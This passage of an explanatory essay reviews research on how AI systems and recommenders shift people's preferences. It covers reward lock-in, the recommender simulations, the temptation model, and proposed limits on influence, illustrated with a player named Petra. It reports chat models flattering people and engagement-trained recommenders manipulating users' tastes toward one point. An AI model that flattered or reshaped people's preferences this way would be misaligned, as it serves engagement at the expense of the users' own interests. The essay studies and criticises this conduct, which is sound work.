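The case for the final objective is that people often judge things better in hindsight. But this objective gives the system even more freedom, because Petra's original objection no longer counts at all. Easier boards win by 100 to 10 over a single day, because they turn Petra into someone who approves of them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat models resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. That would help explain why chat models flatter people,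 though the comparison depends on several simplifications.

Serving Petra's initial preferences protects her here only because the system started early enough. If the company waits until she has played easy boards for a month before asking what she wants, her "initial" preference will be for easy boards. The system will keep supplying them, and if she comes to like hard boards again, it will make the game easier until she goes back to preferring easy ones. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

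A system that serves people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it while he is miserable. The equivalent in the puzzle game would be if Petra badly wanted to reach level 500 and the system kept helping her advance long after progress had started to bore her.

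The natural-shift objective avoids some of this by letting Petra's tastes change as they would have without the system's influence. If she would have tired of puzzles by spring, the system evaluates the spring boards by her tastes at that point. But it still treats the way her preferences would have developed as the best available. It would give a game no credit for teaching her to enjoy patient work if she would never have learned to on her own. It also fails Derek, whose ambition would have lasted if the system had left him alone.

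Whether the constrained objective allows easier boards in the real game depends on how they affect players' preferences, which the experiment did not settle. If easier boards only remove an obstacle for players who already wanted to progress, their preferences develop as before and the system may ease the boards without limit. If easier boards give players a stronger taste for progress, the constraint rules them out, even if every player is delighted. Most absorbing games change somebody's tastes, so a strict version of the constraint would rule out most good games. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy the strict version allows is doing nothing.

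A myopic system doesn't intervene as long as Petra likes hard boards. If she starts the day used to easy ones, it gives her more of them, because easy boards score 100 that day and normal boards score −100. It therefore never gives her the one day of normal boards that would restore her preference for hard ones.

The privileged objective works if the designers choose the right version of Petra, but which version is right is the very question they needed to answer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would weigh up the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and that choice can change the result. In the example, if each version of Petra judges all 30 days, easier boards win unless the version who likes hard boards gets more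 than about 65 percent of the weight.

The last objective is the 2024 paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person thinks it at least as good as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ would expect from policy $\pi$. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The Petra who likes hard boards scores 30 easy days at −3,000 and 30 normal ones at +300, which is enough to rule out the easing. A milder policy, such as easing only the boards on which she has been stuck for 20 rounds, might pass if both versions of her would welcome it.

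The veto makes this objective very cautious. Doing nothing always passes, because it ties with itself, and it is the only option that passes in the examples of Bob and Diana. Unanimity does not guarantee good behavior either. In one of the paper's examples, a system that follows this objective makes a man anxious about dehydration so that he will drink more water. Carroll and colleagues find this result hard to assess.

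They conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are so risk-averse that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the system knows every version of a person's reward function. In real life it would have to learn them, which makes the practical problem harder.

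This conclusion may be too bleak, because the model lets people score actions but gives them no direct way to score a change in themselves. Petra can't say that she wouldn't mind an easy board tonight but doesn't want to become someone who needs easy boards. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this would be useful to add. Endorsing a change means making this kind of judgment, so the model leaves out some of the best evidence for telling a good change from a bad one. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change without a theory of how to do it.

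### Predicting and penalizing a shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a company could predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it, and train the recommender to change them less.

The researchers simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users more predictable when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there. A neural network learned to infer users' preferences from records of what they saw and chose, which a real company would also have, and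 to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences.

Researchers trained a recommender for long-term engagement, and it moved most users' preferences to the same point. They then trained another with two extra terms in its objective. The first measured how much users would have valued the items they chose if they had kept their initial preferences. The second measured how much they would have valued those items if their preferences had developed under a recommender that showed items at random. The new objective adds up the real-time, initial and natural-shift objectives with equal weight, which the researchers describe as hedging their bets.

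| Value of chosen items, judged by | Long-term engagement only | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The items that users chose with the first recommender had slightly negative value when measured by the users' original preferences. The second recommender's higher sum is less impressive than it looks, because it was trained to maximize that sum. It also got 30 percent less engagement than the first. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree.

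Those figures come from training and scoring with the users' true preferences. When the team trained the recommenders on the learned model of users instead, the ranking stayed the same, but the model overrated the manipulative recommender, estimating its sum at 7.17 when the true value was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model to approve a release would make its largest error on the manipulative recommender, which is the system it most needs to catch.

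The researchers also built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so it doesn't show that real recommenders manipulate users. Their baseline isn't neutral either, because users' preferences also drifted under random recommendations. Electronic Arts similarly compared players whose games it adjusted with a group that got random boards. That comparison can show what the adjustment adds, but not how the game itself affects people.

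### When tastes stay fixed and engagement still misleads

Engagement can mislead a company even if nobody's preferences change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to maximize its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Applied to Petra, the impulsive side starts another round with probability $p$ after each one, without thinking. When it doesn't, the reflective side decides. The reflective side still wants more after each round with probability $q$. Each round she wants is worth $v$ to her, and every round costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she plays at all, the average number of rounds $T$ and her average net benefit $S$ are

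$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term of each expression covers the rounds she wants, and the second covers the rounds she plays after she has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness." If $S$ would be negative, her reflective side doesn't open the game.

Say that $W = 1$, $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, so that Petra wants ten rounds on average:

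| Version of the game | Average rounds | Net benefit to Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish ($p = 0$) | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish ($p = 0.8$) | 14 | 1 |
| Holds her interest longer ($p = 0$, $q = 0.93$) | 14 | 7 |
| As moreish as she will put up with ($p = 0.83$) | 15 | 0 |

The company sees 14 rounds in both middle rows and can't tell that one version is worth seven times as much to her. If it keeps making the game more moreish, play rises to 15 rounds and then drops to zero, because she stops opening the game. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. In other cases, a more tempting game is also more enjoyable, and some moreishness benefits her.

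This is pure temptation, and it explains how a studio that cares about its players could still serve them badly. The model doesn't settle which side of Petra the studio should serve, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which makes them a privileged objective. That assumption is easier to accept for a fifteenth round at midnight than for Derek's poetry.

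### Informed preferences

One answer is to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. If Petra's enthusiasm depends on a false belief that she has become brilliant at puzzles, the system should ignore it. It should respect her wish to stop at eleven, even on nights when she keeps playing.

The main objection is that nobody can observe informed preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that one philosopher's ideal judge would have to be omniscient. Inferring such preferences from behavior requires knowing which choices were mistakes, and Petra's late nights could mean either that she loves them or that she can't stop. Even being informed may not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess beforehand.

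A game company can partly test what informed players would want by telling some players how a feature works and seeing whether they still want it. This would reveal preferences that depend on a false belief. The test can't show what a perfectly informed player would say, or whose answer should count when two well-informed players disagree about what a game did to them.

### Standards that belong to a role

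*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. The people it affects should negotiate those standards. The paper argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often on the spot, and that rational choice theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

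In Petra's case, people might agree that a good puzzle game has solvable boards, doesn't fake near misses, and lets players leave without a penalty. These rules don't depend on which version of Petra the system asks, and they rule out the worst conduct without requiring anyone to measure a preference.

The obvious objection is that people have to agree on the standards and enforce them. Publishers, parents and players want different things from a game, and the games they already know have shaped their sense of what is normal. Britain's voluntary guidance on loot boxes is a discouraging precedent. Setting standards for a general-purpose chat model is harder still, because it may act as a tutor, an editor and a confidant within an hour. Standards also leave much undecided. People might agree that a good assistant could remind Alice of her first instruction before it orders the fast food, but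 still disagree about what it should do if she insists.

### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue instead, in *Constructive Alignment*, that systems will shape preferences whatever their designers intend, so designers should govern the shaping. They base this on the claims that people hold several layers of preferences at once, from passing urges to lasting values; that all the layers change; and that interaction helps create them. They object that the veto rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations.

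They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It shouldn't set her urges against her deeper commitments, lead her somewhere she will regret, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or close off her options while it is unsure what she wants. The remaining limit is on influence itself:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

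$\Delta_\theta$ is the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. $B$ limits the total shift over time, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the shift in any one step. The baseline can be inaction or an active alternative, such as a human tutor for a teaching system.

Constant and Levieux found that games that adapted their difficulty left players highly overconfident. Secretly giving players easier boards might therefore violate the limit on false beliefs, even if players loved those boards.

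The framework's main weakness, which Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, is that it doesn't specify the baseline, the size of either limit or how to measure distance. A company could therefore adopt all five limits and set them wherever it liked. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a do-nothing baseline is wrong for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

A less obvious problem with the limit on regret is that it uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so if a system has changed Petra enough, she will regret nothing. The final objective fails in the same way, and only the limit on influence prevents a system from changing her that much.

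Game experiments could supply some of the missing numbers, such as how far tastes normally move in a month without adaptation, but they can't show how much movement is too much. Kanwal and Tran also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which is useful even without those numbers. A tile game played for twenty minutes a month needs less scrutiny than an assistant that someone consults about everything.

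### Better measurement and more control

The last response keeps preferences as the target but measures them better and gives people more control. A company could ask players how they feel as well as counting the rounds they play, ask again after the novelty wears off, and let them switch features off. It could also withhold each feature from a random group of players and compare what they want with what other players want. This is the easiest response to try, and the other three need much of the same evidence.

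How quickly a system should update its picture of a person is a hard question. Tomašev and colleagues simulate populations in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a model $M$ of its user's values $V$, and corrects a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap at each step:

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)M(t) + \lambda V(t)$$

If a person's values move steadily by an amount $v$ per step, the assistant's model of them trails by $v/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is about ten steps behind. In the simulation, assistants also pull people toward this outdated picture, and a strong pull can keep people from adapting when the world changes. The pull is built into the simulation as an assumption, so the result is a warning rather than evidence that real assistants do this. Updating faster reduces the lag, but an assistant that immediately serves every new want will also serve the ones it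 has just caused.

The main objection to this response is that a system can shape the answers it measures. How people are asked also affects their answers. Kanwal and Tran review research in which stated preferences depended on whether people had to choose an option, rate it or price it. And switches protect only people who know what to switch off.

Even so, the evidence on self-imposed limits suggests a way to handle Alice's conflicting instructions. Her assistant could treat her rule about unhealthy food like the time limits in the phone experiment, so that canceling it takes effect only the next day. Nobody would have to decide which instruction was right, because a craving would usually pass by then, while a real change of mind would last.

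The delay wouldn't help if the assistant had spent months soothing her worries, because she would cancel the rule and calmly wait a day. To detect that, the developer would need to randomly assign many people like Alice either to assistants that soothed their worries or to assistants that left them alone, and then compare the two groups. The comparison could show that the assistants had changed what people wanted, but not whether those people had lost a useful concern for their health or got over a needless anxiety. Their medical records might help answer that.
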